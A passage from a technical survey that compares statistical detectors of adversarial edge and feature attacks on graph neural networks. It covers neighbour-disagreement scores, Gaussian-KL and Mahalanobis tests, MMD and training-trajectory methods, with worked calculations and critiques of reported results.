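| Node at (0.9, 0.1), four neighbours agree and one is at (0.1, 0.9) | 0.35 | 0.70 |
| Node at (0.1, 0.9), four neighbours at (0.9, 0.1) | 1.76 | 0 |
| Node at (0.1, 0.9), four neighbours also at (0.1, 0.9) | 0 | 0 |

The fourth row could result from an attack on the node's own features, which flips its prediction while its neighbours still agree with each other. Such an attack changes only prox1. The fifth row could describe either an ordinary node of the second class or a node of the first class whose neighbours an attacker has entirely replaced, because both give the same scores.

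The order of the distributions in the KL divergence affects prox1 but not prox2, which includes each pair in both orders. Prox1 puts the node's prediction first, so prox1 is 0.51 when the node's prediction is uncertain and its neighbours' are confident, compared with 0.37 when these are reversed.

### From two scores to an alarm

Zhang and colleagues set thresholds by fitting a normal distribution to the logarithms of clean scores. The logarithm helps because most clean nodes in a homophilous graph score close to zero and a few score much higher, so a normal distribution fits the raw scores poorly. They fit each of the two scores separately and flag a node if either score exceeds its own threshold.

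Suppose the threshold for prox1 is 0.26, as in the earlier example, and the log of prox2 has mean −2.5 and standard deviation 1 on clean nodes. With a 5% tail, the threshold for prox2 is 0.43. The attacked paper scores 0.51 on prox1 and 1.17 on prox2, so it exceeds both thresholds. The node with one neighbour whose prediction differs also exceeds both, whether or not an attacker added that neighbour.

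Flagging a node when either score crosses its threshold increases false alarms. If each threshold alone flags 5% of clean nodes, the two together flag between 5% and 10%, depending on how often they flag the same ones. An operator who wants 5% overall must use a stricter threshold for each score. The Gaussian assumption isn't essential. *Conformalized Adversarial Attack Detection* presents a way to control false alarms without assuming a distribution, although it tests whole graphs rather than single nodes.

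### Results against Nettack and Metattack

Zhang and colleagues tested the detector on 40 target nodes in each of three graphs: the citation networks Cora and Citeseer, and the political blog network Polblogs. They used Nettack to attack a GCN, changing only edges. The attack reduced the GCN's accuracy on the targets from 87.0% to 16.0% on Cora and from 87.5% to 15.5% on Citeseer.

With the false-positive rate below 15%, the detector caught 79.5% of the attacked nodes on Cora, 88.5% on Citeseer and 77.5% on Polblogs, which is good for such a simple test. As in the worked example, comparing the neighbours with each other worked better than comparing them with the node itself. With only 40 targets, a recall near 80% has a standard error of about six percentage points, and repeated runs on the same targets only partly reduce it, so the gap between Cora and Polblogs could easily be chance.

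Results against Metattack were much weaker. On Cora the AUC was 0.65 for prox1 and 0.72 for prox2, and on Citeseer it was 0.61 and 0.73. Both scores partly distinguish the nodes Metattack touched from clean ones, but a threshold that catches most of the touched nodes will also flag a large share of the clean nodes.

Zhang and colleagues suspect that Nettack was easier to detect because its constraints hide the changes globally but not locally. Zügner and colleagues designed Nettack to preserve the degree distribution of the whole graph, which does not prevent the target's neighbours from having conflicting predictions. This explanation seems right, but Zhang and colleagues did not test it, for example by adding a local constraint to Nettack and measuring how much recall falls.

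It also doesn't explain the difference between the two attacks, since Metattack has no constraint on local predictions either. I think the more likely reason is that Metattack spreads its edits thinly. Cora's largest connected component has about 5,000 edges, so a 5% budget allows about 250 changes, which can touch up to 500 nodes once each. A typical victim may therefore look like the third row of the table, where one of five neighbours disagrees. If each neighbour of a clean node independently has a 10% chance of disagreeing, about a third of clean nodes with five neighbours also have exactly one that disagrees, and no threshold on these scores can separate them from the victims.

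Flagging a node also doesn't identify its correct class. Regol, Pal and Coates (2020) call the 2019 detector "promising (albeit not foolproof)" in *Node Copying for Protection Against Graph Neural Network Topology Attacks* and propose a way to correct predictions for the nodes it flags. They copy a flagged node's features into the positions of ten similar nodes, run the GCN at each position and average the predictions. In their tests, the attacker replaced half of a node's edges with edges to nodes in other classes. With ten labelled nodes per class, copying raised accuracy on the attacked nodes from 51.2% to 56.2% on Cora, from 42.2% to 50.3% on Citeseer and from 51.7% to 63.3% on PubMed, another citation network. A network that ignored the graph did slightly better on PubMed, at 65.8%.

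If a detector has many false positives, it matters how such a repair affects clean nodes. Regol and colleagues say that it usually leaves a clean node's predicted class unchanged, which would make a false alarm fairly harmless. But their experiments assumed perfect knowledge of which nodes were under attack, so the accuracy figures don't include the effect of a real detector's errors.

### Testing a set of nodes

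In 2021 Zhang and colleagues followed the 2019 detector with two tests. One is again a threshold test for a single node, for targeted attacks. The other is the MMD test mentioned earlier, for a set of suspect nodes.

The single-node test uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence of a neighbourhood instead of average KL divergences. For more than two distributions, the usual version compares each one with their mean. For the four neighbours in the worked example, the mean is (0.5, 0.5) and the divergence is 0.37 nats. Unlike prox2, this score can't exceed the logarithm of the number of classes.

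Pooling helps when an attack changes each node only slightly, as in the earlier example of a shifted mean. The gain is smaller on a graph than for independent observations, because nearby nodes share neighbours and their predictions are correlated.

The defender has to supply a candidate set, such as all the accounts opened on the same day, because the test evaluates a given set and does not search for one. The defender also has to supply a suitable set of clean nodes for comparison. If the candidates come from a part of the graph where fields naturally mix and the clean nodes don't, the two samples will differ even without an attack.

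Besides the usual benchmarks, Zhang and colleagues applied their method to a real network of Bitcoin transactions to illustrate its potential practical benefit. A transaction network is a more realistic target for an attack than a citation network, but one demonstration provides little evidence of how often the method's alarms would be correct in regular use.

### Measuring the variance of a neighbourhood

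Xu, Yao and colleagues (2022), in *Detecting Topology Attacks against Graph Neural Networks*, start from the same observation about conflicting neighbours but measure the conflict differently. They point out that a GNN's prediction for each neighbour already averages in information from that neighbour's own neighbours, including the node under test, and that this smoothing hides part of the disagreement. Their detector, DETECTA, therefore first undoes some of the smoothing.

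It works as follows:

1. Train a linear GCN on the suspect graph, and compute for every node a class distribution that depends only on the node's own features.
2. From each neighbour of the node under test, start ten random walks of three steps. The walks favor nodes that support the neighbour's current predicted class.
3. Add up the class distributions along each walk, with weights that shrink by a factor of 0.8 per step, and average over the walks.
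4. Score the node by the variance of these sums along their first principal component, the direction in which they vary most.

DETECTA differs most from an average over pairs in its last step. An attack usually pushes a node towards one class, which splits the neighbours into two groups, and nearly all of the variance lies along the line between them. Natural differences between neighbours can vary in several directions. Suppose six neighbours each give a probability of 0.9 to one of three classes and 0.05 to the other two. If they split evenly between two classes, prox2 is 1.47 and the variance along the first component is 0.36. If they split evenly among all three, prox2 rises to 1.97 but the variance along the first component falls to 0.24. DETECTA therefore ranks the two-way split as more suspicious, the opposite of prox2's ranking.

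Xu and colleagues compared DETECTA with the two earlier detectors on four citation networks. Each targeted attack had 40 targets, and each global attack had a budget of 5% of the edges. IG-JSMA, like FGA, is a targeted attack that uses gradients. DICE randomly deletes edges within classes and adds edges between them. The table gives the AUC averaged over the four graphs.

| Attack | 2019 test (KL) | 2021 test (Jensen–Shannon) | DETECTA, variance | DETECTA, similarity |
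| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nettack, direct | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| FGA | 0.81 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| IG-JSMA | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| DICE | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.76 | 0.78 |
| Metattack | 0.61 | 0.71 | 0.86 | 0.79 |
| Nettack, influencer | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.67 |

These runs broadly confirm the original pattern for the 2019 test, which does well against direct targeted attacks and poorly against global ones, but it performs somewhat worse than originally reported. The original Citeseer result (88.5% recall at 15% false positives) implies an AUC of at least about 0.87, unless the ROC curve has an odd shape, and Xu and colleagues found 0.78 for Nettack on that graph. They ran a competitor's method at its default settings, with their own attack budgets and data splits, and any of these could account for the gap.

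The largest improvement is against Metattack, from 0.61 to 0.86 for the variance score. The 0.86 is an average of results that range from 0.75 on Cora to 0.94 on Cora-ML. Undoing the smoothing seems to account for much of the gain. When Xu and colleagues gave the KL test the updated neighbour features on Citeseer, its AUC rose from 0.59 to 0.80 against Metattack and from 0.78 to 0.83 against Nettack. But the same change made the Jensen–Shannon test worse against Metattack.

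None of the detectors does well against influencer attacks. The target keeps its original neighbours, so a detector can only look for a shift in those neighbours' predictions.

I would not rely much on the last column. The score in this variant is the largest eigenvalue of a matrix of similarities between neighbours, $\exp(-\kappa\|R_i-R_j\|^2)$ with $\kappa=0.01$, where $R_i$ is the weighted sum for neighbour $i$. The weights along a walk add up to 2.95, so the squared distance between two neighbours is at most 17.4 and their similarity is at least 0.84. The largest eigenvalue for $m$ neighbours therefore lies between $1+0.84(m-1)$ and $m$. This means a node with six neighbours (at least 5.2) always scores higher than a node with five (at most 5), whatever the neighbours predict.

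If the code follows the printed formula, this score mostly counts a node's neighbours, and disagreement among them lowers it. It could still detect Nettack, since targeted attacks add edges and, as Xu and colleagues note, the targets tend to have many neighbours to begin with. The targets' high initial number of neighbours would also fit the score's lead against influencer attacks, which don't change the target's neighbourhood. The variance score doesn't have this problem, so it is better evidence that disagreement between neighbours can reveal an attack.

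These figures are all AUCs. DETECTA ranks nodes without setting a threshold, so its recall at a given false-positive rate, such as 5%, remains unknown.

### Later use and replication

*FocusedCleaner* (Zhu, Tong and colleagues, 2022) uses the neighbour-disagreement scores to repair a poisoned graph. It computes prox1, prox2 and a Jensen–Shannon score twice for each node, once from the GNN's predictions and once from the node features, after compressing them to as many dimensions as there are classes. It then fits a mixture of Gaussians to these six scores across all the nodes in the poisoned graph, so it needs no clean reference. Nodes that fit the mixture badly become suspects, and the method searches only their edges for ones to delete.

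Restricting the search to deletions makes sense because Metattack mainly inserts edges. In a test on Cora with a budget of 506 changes, it inserted 495 edges and deleted only 11. But the default setting would be useless as a detector, because it treats the highest-scoring 40% of nodes as suspects at the first step. It is acceptable for narrowing down a search, since a second method decides which edges to remove.

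A search found no replication from 2025 or 2026 of the 2019 or 2021 tests, so the runs by Xu and colleagues remain the main outside check on both. *Trapping Attacker in Dilemma* (2026) uses other signals for a related problem, backdoors, where an attacker trains a model to predict a chosen class whenever a particular trigger, here a few added nodes, is attached to a victim node. Its detector, PRAETORIAN, looks for unusual correlations among the attached nodes and for nodes with an unusual influence on the victim's prediction, which shifts when the defender masks them.

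On average, 98% of the nodes PRAETORIAN flagged were part of an attack. It missed more attacks when the trigger was a single node and the victim already belonged to the attacker's chosen class, because masking the trigger then hardly changed the prediction. A neighbour-disagreement test would have similar trouble, because the attack doesn't need to change the victim's predicted class.

### Where the comparison breaks down

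All of these scores rely on clean neighbours having similar predictions. In a graph with two classes where each neighbour has a 90% chance of sharing a node's class, a clean node with four neighbours has an even split, as in the worked example, about 5% of the time. If edges are unrelated to class and the two classes are equally common, this rises to 37.5%. The even split, which gets the most suspicious score possible, is then common among clean nodes, and a threshold high enough to avoid flagging them would also miss the attack.

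This problem follows from the formulas, but nobody seems to have measured its size. Cora, Cora-ML, Citeseer, PubMed and Polblogs are all homophilous. A detector would be especially useful on the heterophilous graphs in Ngo and colleagues' benchmark, where the best attacks caused well over half of the targets to be misclassified with a single edge. Prox2 might still work on one kind of heterophilous graph. If nearly all of a node's neighbours belong to the same opposite class, as in a network that links buyers only to sellers, prox1 is high for every clean node but prox2 stays near zero. An attacker who adds edges within a class then raises prox2. So prox2 requires only that a node's neighbours resemble each other, which is a weaker condition than requiring them to resemble the node.

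Even in a homophilous graph, some clean nodes sit on the border between classes. A biophysics paper may cite two biology papers and two physics papers, which gives the same scores as the worked example. These false alarms will fall repeatedly on interdisciplinary papers, or on customers who belong to two communities, so the operator of a live system might learn to ignore alarms on such nodes.

The number of neighbours, $m$, also affects the scores. For an even split, prox2 equals the divergence between the two groups multiplied by $m/(2(m-1))$. In the example, this gives 1.76 for two neighbours, 1.17 for four and close to 0.88 for very many. Splits also occur by chance far more often with two neighbours than with twenty. A single threshold for the whole graph is therefore stricter for poorly connected nodes. Separate thresholds for different degrees would help if there are enough clean nodes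 of each degree.

Prox2 is undefined for a node with one neighbour, because $m(m-1)$ is zero and there are no pairs to compare. The version that Zhu and colleagues use has the same denominator, so an implementation of either has to skip the score or set it to an arbitrary value. That leaves prox1, which compares the node with a neighbour that may have determined its prediction. Nodes with one neighbour matter because they are the easiest to attack. If the attacker adds an edge, the node has two neighbours and prox2 can be computed. If the attacker deletes the one genuine edge and adds another, the node still has one neighbour, its prediction probably matches that neighbour's, and neither test detects anything unusual.

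A node's prediction disagrees most with its neighbours' when the attacker controls half of the neighbourhood, and the disagreement disappears when the attacker controls all of it. Replacing every neighbour of a node with degree $d$ takes $2d$ changes, which fits within Nettack's usual budget of $d+2$ for nodes with one or two neighbours. Nettack doesn't try to replace every neighbour, since it looks only for the changes that damage the prediction most.

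Overconfident models cause a different problem. If a model predicts (0.999, 0.001) and (0.001, 0.999) for two groups of neighbours instead of (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9), the KL divergence between them rises from 1.76 to 6.89, though the predicted classes are the same. A clean node whose prediction matches those of nine of its ten neighbours then has a prox1 of 0.69, which is higher than that of the attacked paper in the example. Setting the threshold on clean nodes from the same model partly corrects for this, but the clean scores still depend heavily on the model's confidence in its predictions for the few neighbours that disagree.

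Zhu and colleagues soften the predictions by dividing the class scores by a temperature before applying the softmax. With their default temperature of 2, the divergence between the overconfident groups falls from 6.89 to 3.24. Jensen–Shannon divergence needs this correction less because it has an upper bound. For an even split, it rises only from 0.37 to 0.69 as the predictions become overconfident.

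Poisoning can make the comparison fail even when a node's neighbourhood is not unusual. Weights trained on a graph poisoned by Metattack can misclassify nodes even on the clean graph. If the model assigns a node and all its neighbours to the same wrong class, every disagreement score is close to zero. Poisoning also affects the threshold, because the scores on supposedly clean nodes come from the same poisoned model, and the defender may not know which nodes are clean. If the defender has data from before the attack, training a second model on it would avoid both problems.

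## Have the features or hidden representations left the clean distribution?

The detectors in this section use data from before an attack to learn what clean node features or hidden representations look like, then measure how far those of the suspect graph have moved. Unlike neighbour-disagreement tests, they don't require connected nodes to resemble each other, so they could in principle work on heterophilous graphs too.

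The simplest version applies the Gaussian KL formula to a batch of nodes. The studies discussed below test closely related detectors, some on graphs and some on images, but none tests this exact detector on attacked graphs, so the evidence for it is indirect.

### The Gaussian-KL procedure

The batch can be every node of an incoming graph or a suspicious subset of them.

1. Train a GNN on clean data, freeze its weights and choose one of its layers.
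2. Run the GNN on clean reference nodes and reduce their representations to $d$ dimensions. The usual method is principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps the directions in which the clean nodes vary most.
3. Compute the clean mean $\mu_0$ and sample covariance $S_0$, and replace $S_0$ with a shrunken version $\Sigma_0=(1-\lambda)S_0+\lambda\,\frac{\mathrm{tr}(S_0)}{d}I$.
4. Run the same GNN on the incoming batch, apply the same projection, and compute $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ in the same way.
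5. Compute the KL divergence of the batch's Gaussian from the clean one.
6. Raise an alarm if the result exceeds a threshold, such as the 95th percentile of the scores of clean batches of the same size.

The defender has to keep the weights frozen because two GNNs trained on the same data can arrange their hidden features differently. If the defender retrained the model on the suspect graph, the divergence could be large even without an attack. The procedure therefore works best against evasion. To check for poisoning, the defender can still pass the suspect training graph through an older model trained on clean data.

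The choice of layer determines which attacks the detector can find. If an attacker edits only edges, the input node features stay the same, so the defender needs to test a hidden layer. In an image classifier, Gao and colleagues compared five layers and found the largest difference between clean and attacked images in the second-to-last one. The late layers of a GNN may behave similarly, but training pushes them to separate the classes, so clean nodes form clusters there and a single Gaussian fits them poorly.

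Shrinkage mixes the sample covariance with a multiple of the identity matrix that has the same average variance. This keeps the matrix invertible when the batch has few nodes, but the clean and batch covariances need the same $\lambda$. Suppose two clean features have variances of 1 and 0.01, and an incoming batch has the same variances. Applying shrinkage with $\lambda=0.1$ only to the batch covariance gives a divergence of 1.58 nats, when it should be zero.

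Shrinkage and PCA can also hide an attack. Suppose an attacker shifts the second feature by 0.2, or two standard deviations. Without shrinkage, the mean-shift term is 2 nats. It drops to 0.34 with $\lambda=0.1$ on both covariances, and to zero if PCA keeps only the first feature. A defender who chooses $d$ and $\lambda$ for stable scores on clean data may therefore remove the directions in which an attack is easiest to see.

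Testing the whole graph dilutes the effect of a targeted attack. If an attacker moves 40 of Cora-ML's 2,810 nodes by three standard deviations in one direction, the divergence rises by about 0.005 nats. With 16 features and independent nodes, clean batches of this size have an average divergence of 0.027 nats from sampling error alone, with a standard deviation of 0.003. The attack raises the divergence by about one and a half of these standard deviations, so at a 5% false-positive rate the detector would miss it more than half the time.

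### Scoring one node

Scoring nodes separately avoids this dilution. The detector skips step 4 and computes each node's squared Mahalanobis distance $D^2$ from the clean mean. It can then flag a node with an unusually large distance, but it can't detect a change in the spread of a group of nodes or in the correlations between their features.

A node's degree also affects its score. If a representation were the plain average of a node's own features and its neighbours', all independent with variance 1, its variance would be 1/2 for a node with one neighbour and 1/20 for a node with 19. A Gaussian fitted to all nodes together would mostly flag nodes with few neighbours. These are also the easiest nodes to attack, so the defender can't ignore the alarms. Fitting separate Gaussians for different ranges of degree would help, given enough clean nodes in each range.

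### One Gaussian or one per class

For a single node, fitting one Gaussian per class avoids the low scores that a global Gaussian gives in the gaps between clusters. For a batch, the defender can group the nodes by predicted class and compare each group with its own clean Gaussian. The KL divergence between two joint distributions of class $c$ and representation $x$ splits accordingly:

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(p(c,x)\,\|\,q(c,x)\big)=\mathrm{KL}\big(p(c)\,\|\,q(c)\big)+\sum_c p(c)\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p(x\mid c)\,\|\,q(x\mid c)\big).$$

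The first term compares the class proportions. The second averages the divergences within each class, and the Gaussian formula can approximate each of these.

A detector that uses only the within-class term can miss an attack completely, because the predicted classes come from the model under attack. Suppose two equally common classes have representations clustered around −1 and +1, and an attacker moves 10% of all nodes from the first cluster to the second, so that they look like typical members of their new class. The within-class term is then zero. The class proportions change from (0.5, 0.5) to (0.4, 0.6), which adds 0.02 nats to the divergence, and a single Gaussian fitted to both clusters also gives about 0.02. The moved nodes don't stand out when tested individually, whether the test uses one Gaussian per class or a single Gaussian for both.

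Separate Gaussians also need more clean data. Ten classes require ten covariance matrices, and a rare class may have too few nodes to estimate its own. Sharing one covariance across classes, as Lee and colleagues did for images, reduces the problem but assumes every cluster has the same shape.

### Results on graph foundation models

Kumar and Mishra (2026), in *Attacking Graph Foundation Models Through Their Shared Representation*, tested the single-node version on graph data. A graph foundation model is one pretrained model for graphs from many domains, and it first maps each graph into a shared representation. They attacked six of these models, fitted a density test to clean representations and scored held-out clean and attacked ones. Their main detection results cover three models:

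- GraphAny computes several simple classifiers and combines them using the distances between their outputs. The test uses these distances.
- GFT turns each node's surroundings into a 768-dimensional embedding, then replaces it with the nearest entries in a learned codebook. The test uses the embedding before this replacement.
- ZeroG places nodes and class descriptions in one text-embedding space and compares them there. The test uses the text embedding.

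| Model | Effective dimension | AUC | Recall at 5% false positives | AUC, adaptive attacker |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GraphAny | 5 | 1.00 | 100% | 0.74 |
| GFT | 3 | 1.00 | 100% | 0.88 |
| ZeroG | 73 | 0.66 | 8% | 0.92 |

The test separates clean from attacked inputs perfectly on GraphAny and GFT, but is of little use on ZeroG. The perfect results may not hold for attacks on a real graph. The GFT attack changes the embedding directly, and Kumar and Mishra treat its success as an upper bound because they have no graph edit that would produce the same change. The GraphAny attack apparently changes the distances directly, since its success rate matches that of a direct attack on the distances in their defence experiments.

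Editing a graph may move its representation only slightly. On OpenGraph, another of the six models, Kumar and Mishra had to change the representation by 40% to 80% of its norm to reduce accuracy on Cora from 75% to 1%, but changing a fifth of the edges moved it by less than 5%. A density test that detects the larger change might easily miss the smaller one.

The most successful realistic attack on GraphAny edits node features, and it seems to work mainly through the classifier outputs. Its effect through the distances was small, at 17 nodes in 1,000, so a defender who monitors only the distances could miss such an attack. However, a test on the outputs reached an AUC of 1.0 once a direct attack on the outputs became effective.

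### Effective dimension

Kumar and Mishra explain the difference between the models by the effective dimension of the clean representation. They measure it with the participation ratio. If $v_i$ is the variance of the clean data along the $i$-th principal direction, this is

$$d_{\mathrm{eff}}=\frac{\big(\sum_i v_i\big)^2}{\sum_i v_i^2}.$$

An embedding whose variance is spread equally over ten directions has an effective dimension of 10. If one direction has a variance of 100 and the other nine each have a variance of 1, the effective dimension is 1.2. GFT's embedding has 768 dimensions but stays close to its codebook, so its effective dimension is only 3. An attack that pushes it in almost any other direction moves it out of the region where clean embeddings lie. ZeroG's embedding spreads over many more directions, which makes a small change harder to detect.

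A calculation supports this explanation. Suppose the clean data are Gaussian and an attack moves a node by three standard deviations in one direction. At a 5% false-positive rate, the Mahalanobis test catches about 71% of such nodes with 3 features, 62% with 5 and 18% with 73. Each extra feature adds natural variation to $D^2$, which makes the same shift harder to detect.

However, the participation ratio depends on the scale of each feature, unlike the feature count in this calculation. If ten features have equal variance and we multiply one of them by ten, the effective dimension falls from 10 to 1.2, while every Mahalanobis distance stays the same. A low effective dimension means that clean data vary little in most directions. An attack with a fixed Euclidean budget then covers many standard deviations if it moves in one of those directions, which is probably why the test did so well on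 GFT.

ZeroG's detector used one Gaussian per class, unlike the detectors for GraphAny and GFT, and Kumar and Mishra describe the attack on ZeroG as low-budget. With only three cases, we can't separate the influence of effective dimension from that of these differences.

Kumar and Mishra's results for two other models, OpenGraph (1,024-dimensional representations) and AnyGraph (512), suggest that the direction in which an attack shifts the representations matters too. Even when the attack had ruined the model's performance, the best detectors reached AUCs of only 0.72 for OpenGraph and 0.67 for AnyGraph. According to them, the damaging change lay in directions where clean representations already vary a lot. A Mahalanobis test gives such changes little weight, and a PCA step that keeps the high-variance directions wouldn't help.

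### An attacker who tries to look normal

The adaptive attacker tries to cause errors as usual, but adds a penalty for leaving the clean distribution. Kumar and Mishra respond with a two-sided test, which also flags representations that are too close to the clean mean. With 20 Gaussian features, for example, 95% of clean nodes have $D^2$ between 9.6 and 34.2, so a node with $D^2=1$ is suspiciously close to the mean.

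They increased the weight of the penalty step by step, with two random seeds. Attack success is the relative loss of accuracy.

| Penalty | GraphAny: attack success | GraphAny: AUC | GFT: attack success | GFT: AUC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.37 | 1.00 | 0.48 | 1.00 |
| Weakest | 0.12 | 0.54 | 0.58 | 0.87 |
| Second | 0.06 | 0.60 | 0.38 | 0.88 |
| Third | 0.03 | 0.72 | 0.23 | 0.88 |
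| Strongest | 0.01 | 0.75 | 0.18 | 0.88 |

On GraphAny, the attacker can bring detection close to chance only by giving up two thirds of the attack's effect. Stronger penalties make the attack weaker and easier to detect, because they push the representations too close to the clean mean.

The GFT results are less reassuring. With the weakest penalty, the attack succeeds more often than it did without one, and the AUC falls to 0.87. If the clean and attacked scores were normal with equal variance, this AUC would correspond to a recall of about 48% at a 5% false-positive rate. Escaping about half of the time may be enough for an attacker, although Kumar and Mishra conclude that no setting gives a strong attack that also escapes the monitor.

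The 0.92 for ZeroG is misleading because an attacker can always drop a penalty that makes detection easier. The AUC of 0.66 for the ordinary attack is the better guide. A stronger attacker who knew about the two-sided test would aim for an average distance from the clean mean, but the penalty sweep doesn't include this attack.

Another of Kumar and Mishra's attacks targets detectors that use class-conditional Gaussians instead of a global one. It pushes a representation towards the clean distribution of a wrong class, so that the representation looks typical of that class. On GraphAny, the class-conditional detector performed worse than chance against this attack, but the attack's success rate was only 0.015, compared with 0.38 for an ordinary attack with the same budget. On GFT, the attack succeeded more often than the ordinary one (0.66 against 0.46) and also evaded the class-conditional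 detector. The global two-sided test still reached an AUC of 0.85, which is why Kumar and Mishra prefer it.

A global Gaussian can still miss nodes that move between clusters, so this doesn't mean it is better in general. On GFT, the attacked embeddings must have differed from clean ones in a way the global test could measure. A defender could run both tests, with stricter thresholds to keep the overall false-positive rate the same.

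### Comparing samples with a learned kernel

MMD avoids the Gaussian approximation altogether. The learned kernel that Gao and colleagues used for images combines two comparisons:

$$k(x,y)=\big[(1-\epsilon)\,\kappa\big(\phi(x),\phi(y)\big)+\epsilon\big]\,q(x,y).$$

Here $\phi$ gives the features from the classifier's second-to-last layer, $\kappa$ is a Gaussian kernel on those features, and $q$ is a Gaussian kernel on the raw images. The defender splits both the clean and the suspect samples into two parts. The defender uses the first part to tune $\epsilon$ and both bandwidths to maximise the estimated squared MMD divided by its standard deviation, which approximately maximises recall, and then runs the test on the second part.

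Among the valid tests compared on sets of 500 images, the learned kernel had the highest recall against all six attacks. In a GNN, the hidden representations could replace $\phi$. But the defender needs a suspect set large enough to split, which rules out small groups of nodes.

Gao and colleagues also tried MMD on features based on the Mahalanobis distance. On clean images, the test's false alarm rate was far above the intended 5%, so they left it out of later comparisons. They attribute the false alarms to the features' sensitivity to any small disturbance. A distance that separates attacked inputs well can therefore still produce an unreliable test when it is used as an input to another method.

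The usual way to set an MMD threshold is to shuffle the two samples together many times and recompute the statistic, which assumes that the observations are independent. Attacked images may not be, for instance when an attacker makes several versions of one original. Gao and colleagues replaced shuffling with a wild bootstrap, which multiplies the terms of the statistic by correlated random numbers. On a graph, even clean nodes are dependent. The wild bootstrap would need changes before a graph detector could use it, because it relies on observations having an order, as in a time series, and nodes have no such order.

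In one experiment, an adaptive attacker generated images meant to fool the classifier while keeping the MMD statistic low. Only 61% of them fooled the classifier, compared with 100% for an ordinary attack, and the MMD test still detected the attack. The attacker optimized against a kernel with fixed parameters, while the real test tunes its kernel to each suspect set. This gives the defender an advantage, but a more determined attacker could simulate the tuning step.

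### KL between average feature vectors

In *A Statistical Method for Attack-Agnostic Adversarial Attack Detection with Compressive Sensing Comparison*, Wimalasuriya and Tragoudas (2025) apply KL divergence to hidden features. They average the feature vectors of a set of images, normalise the result, and treat its entries as probabilities. The score for two such vectors is the average of the KL divergences in the two directions.

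The KL divergence between normalised average features measures the change in how the total activation is divided among the features, and ignores how much each feature varies. Suppose a clean set has average features (2, 2) and a suspect set has (3, 1). Normalised to sum to one, these become (0.5, 0.5) and (0.75, 0.25), and the divergence is 0.14 nats whatever the variances. The Gaussian KL divergence takes the variances into account. If the features are independent, it is 1 nat when both have variance 1, but only 0.01 nats when both have variance 100, because a difference of this size is then unremarkable.

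The two measures can also give completely different results. If an attack multiplied every feature by ten, the normalised averages would stay the same and the score would be zero, while the Gaussian divergence would usually be large. Results for one measure therefore give little information about the other. The normalised version also needs positive entries, since the logarithm is undefined otherwise.

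The full detector runs two classifiers, one on ordinary images and one on compressed images, since compression removes some of the adversarial noise. It works as follows:

1. Before deployment, record for each class how the divergences between sets of clean images are distributed.
2. For a new image, create a batch by adding random noise to copies of it, and measure how far the batch is from each class.
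3. Do this with both classifiers, which gives two lists of distances.
4. Flag the image if the Euclidean distance between the lists exceeds a threshold.

A single input has no covariance, but creating a batch from it gets around this. A graph detector could create one by recomputing a node's representation several times, deleting a few random edges around the node each time. The spread of these copies would measure how sensitive the node is to small changes, so the defender would have to compare it with the spread of copies of clean nodes instead of the ordinary clean covariance.

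The detector caught between 97% and 100% of attacked images across three datasets and seven attacks. Wimalasuriya and Tragoudas set the threshold so that every clean image in the test passed. This is defensible, because if the threshold is at least the highest of 10,000 clean scores, a new image from the same source has at most about a one in 10,000 chance of exceeding it. But they also chose the threshold to give good results on the attacked images, which makes the detection rates somewhat optimistic. They didn't test an attacker who knows about the detector. Such an attacker could try to make both classifiers agree on the wrong class.

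### Watching representations during training

All the detectors so far inspect representations from a trained model. *GRIMM* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2024) instead records a node's feature trajectory, which is the path its representation takes from one pass through the training data to the next. Tracking this path suits poisoning, which does much of its damage during training.

In a demonstration with Metattack on Cora, the trajectories of attacked nodes looked different from those of other nodes. Liu and colleagues attribute this to a second convergence, in which an attacked node first moves towards its correct class, then turns towards the wrong one. They support this explanation with a lower bound on a KL divergence.

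The bound concerns the mean squared distance between pairs of trajectories. For two clean trajectories with $n$ steps, they model this distance as normal with mean $\eta^2(1-C)$ and variance $\eta^4(1-C^2)/(12n)$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $C$ is an upper limit on how closely consecutive steps align. For a clean and an attacked trajectory, they assume that the attack diverts $q$ of the steps and raises the mean by $q^2\eta^2/n$. If $P_{\mathrm{non}}$ and $P_{\mathrm{adv}}$ are the two distributions, then

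$$\mathrm{KL}(P_{\mathrm{non}}\,\|\,P_{\mathrm{adv}})\ \ge\ \frac{(q^2\eta^2/n)^2}{2\,\eta^4(1-C^2)/(12n)}=\frac{6q^4}{n(1-C^2)}.$$

The algebra is correct, but the assumptions do nearly all of the work:

- The normal distribution comes from the central limit theorem, which Liu and colleagues apply by treating the training steps as independent. Successive steps of gradient descent are strongly related, and a value of $C$ near 1 means that each step can nearly repeat the direction of the last.
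- The shift in the mean is an assumption about what an attack does. The proof doesn't derive it from changes to the graph, so it partly assumes what it sets out to show.
- The distances to attacked trajectories must not vary much more than the clean ones. If an attack affects some nodes strongly and others hardly at all, this may be false.

With 200 steps, 20 of them diverted, and $C=0.9$, the bound is about 25,000 nats. For two normal distributions with equal variance, a divergence that large would put the means about 225 standard deviations apart. Real detectors make mistakes, so a bound this large suggests that the model of the trajectories is unrealistic. The proof also lets $C$ approach 1, where the clean variance vanishes and the bound becomes infinite.

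Even a correct bound of this kind wouldn't guarantee detection. A small divergence proves that detection is hard, because a test's recall can exceed its false-positive rate by at most $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}/2}$ (Pinsker's inequality), but detection can also be hard when the divergence is large. Suppose 1% of clean observations have a value that never occurs under attack, and the distributions are otherwise the same. Then $\mathrm{KL}(P_{\mathrm{non}}\,\|\,P_{\mathrm{adv}})$ is infinite, yet no test can have a recall more than one percentage point above its false-positive rate. A large divergence does imply good separation if both distributions are normal with similar variances, but then the conclusion again depends on the assumptions.

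The working detector flags nodes without computing a KL divergence. It generates many possible trajectories and discards those close to trajectories from a trusted part of the graph. It keeps the rest as examples of abnormal behaviour and flags any node whose trajectory is close enough to them on average. It then looks for the responsible edge, repairs the graph, and restores an earlier version of the model's weights.

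In the main experiments, the trusted part was a random tenth of each graph, which the attack did not change. With Metattack at a 20% perturbation rate, GRIMM raised a GCN's accuracy from 59.0% to 73.5% on Cora and from 52.3% to 82.1% on Polblogs. On PubMed the gain was smaller, from 70.0% to 75.1%, and four of the five competing defences did better. When the trusted trajectories came from a different graph, accuracy on Cora was 71.0%, so the method can still help a defender who has no trusted part of the suspect graph.

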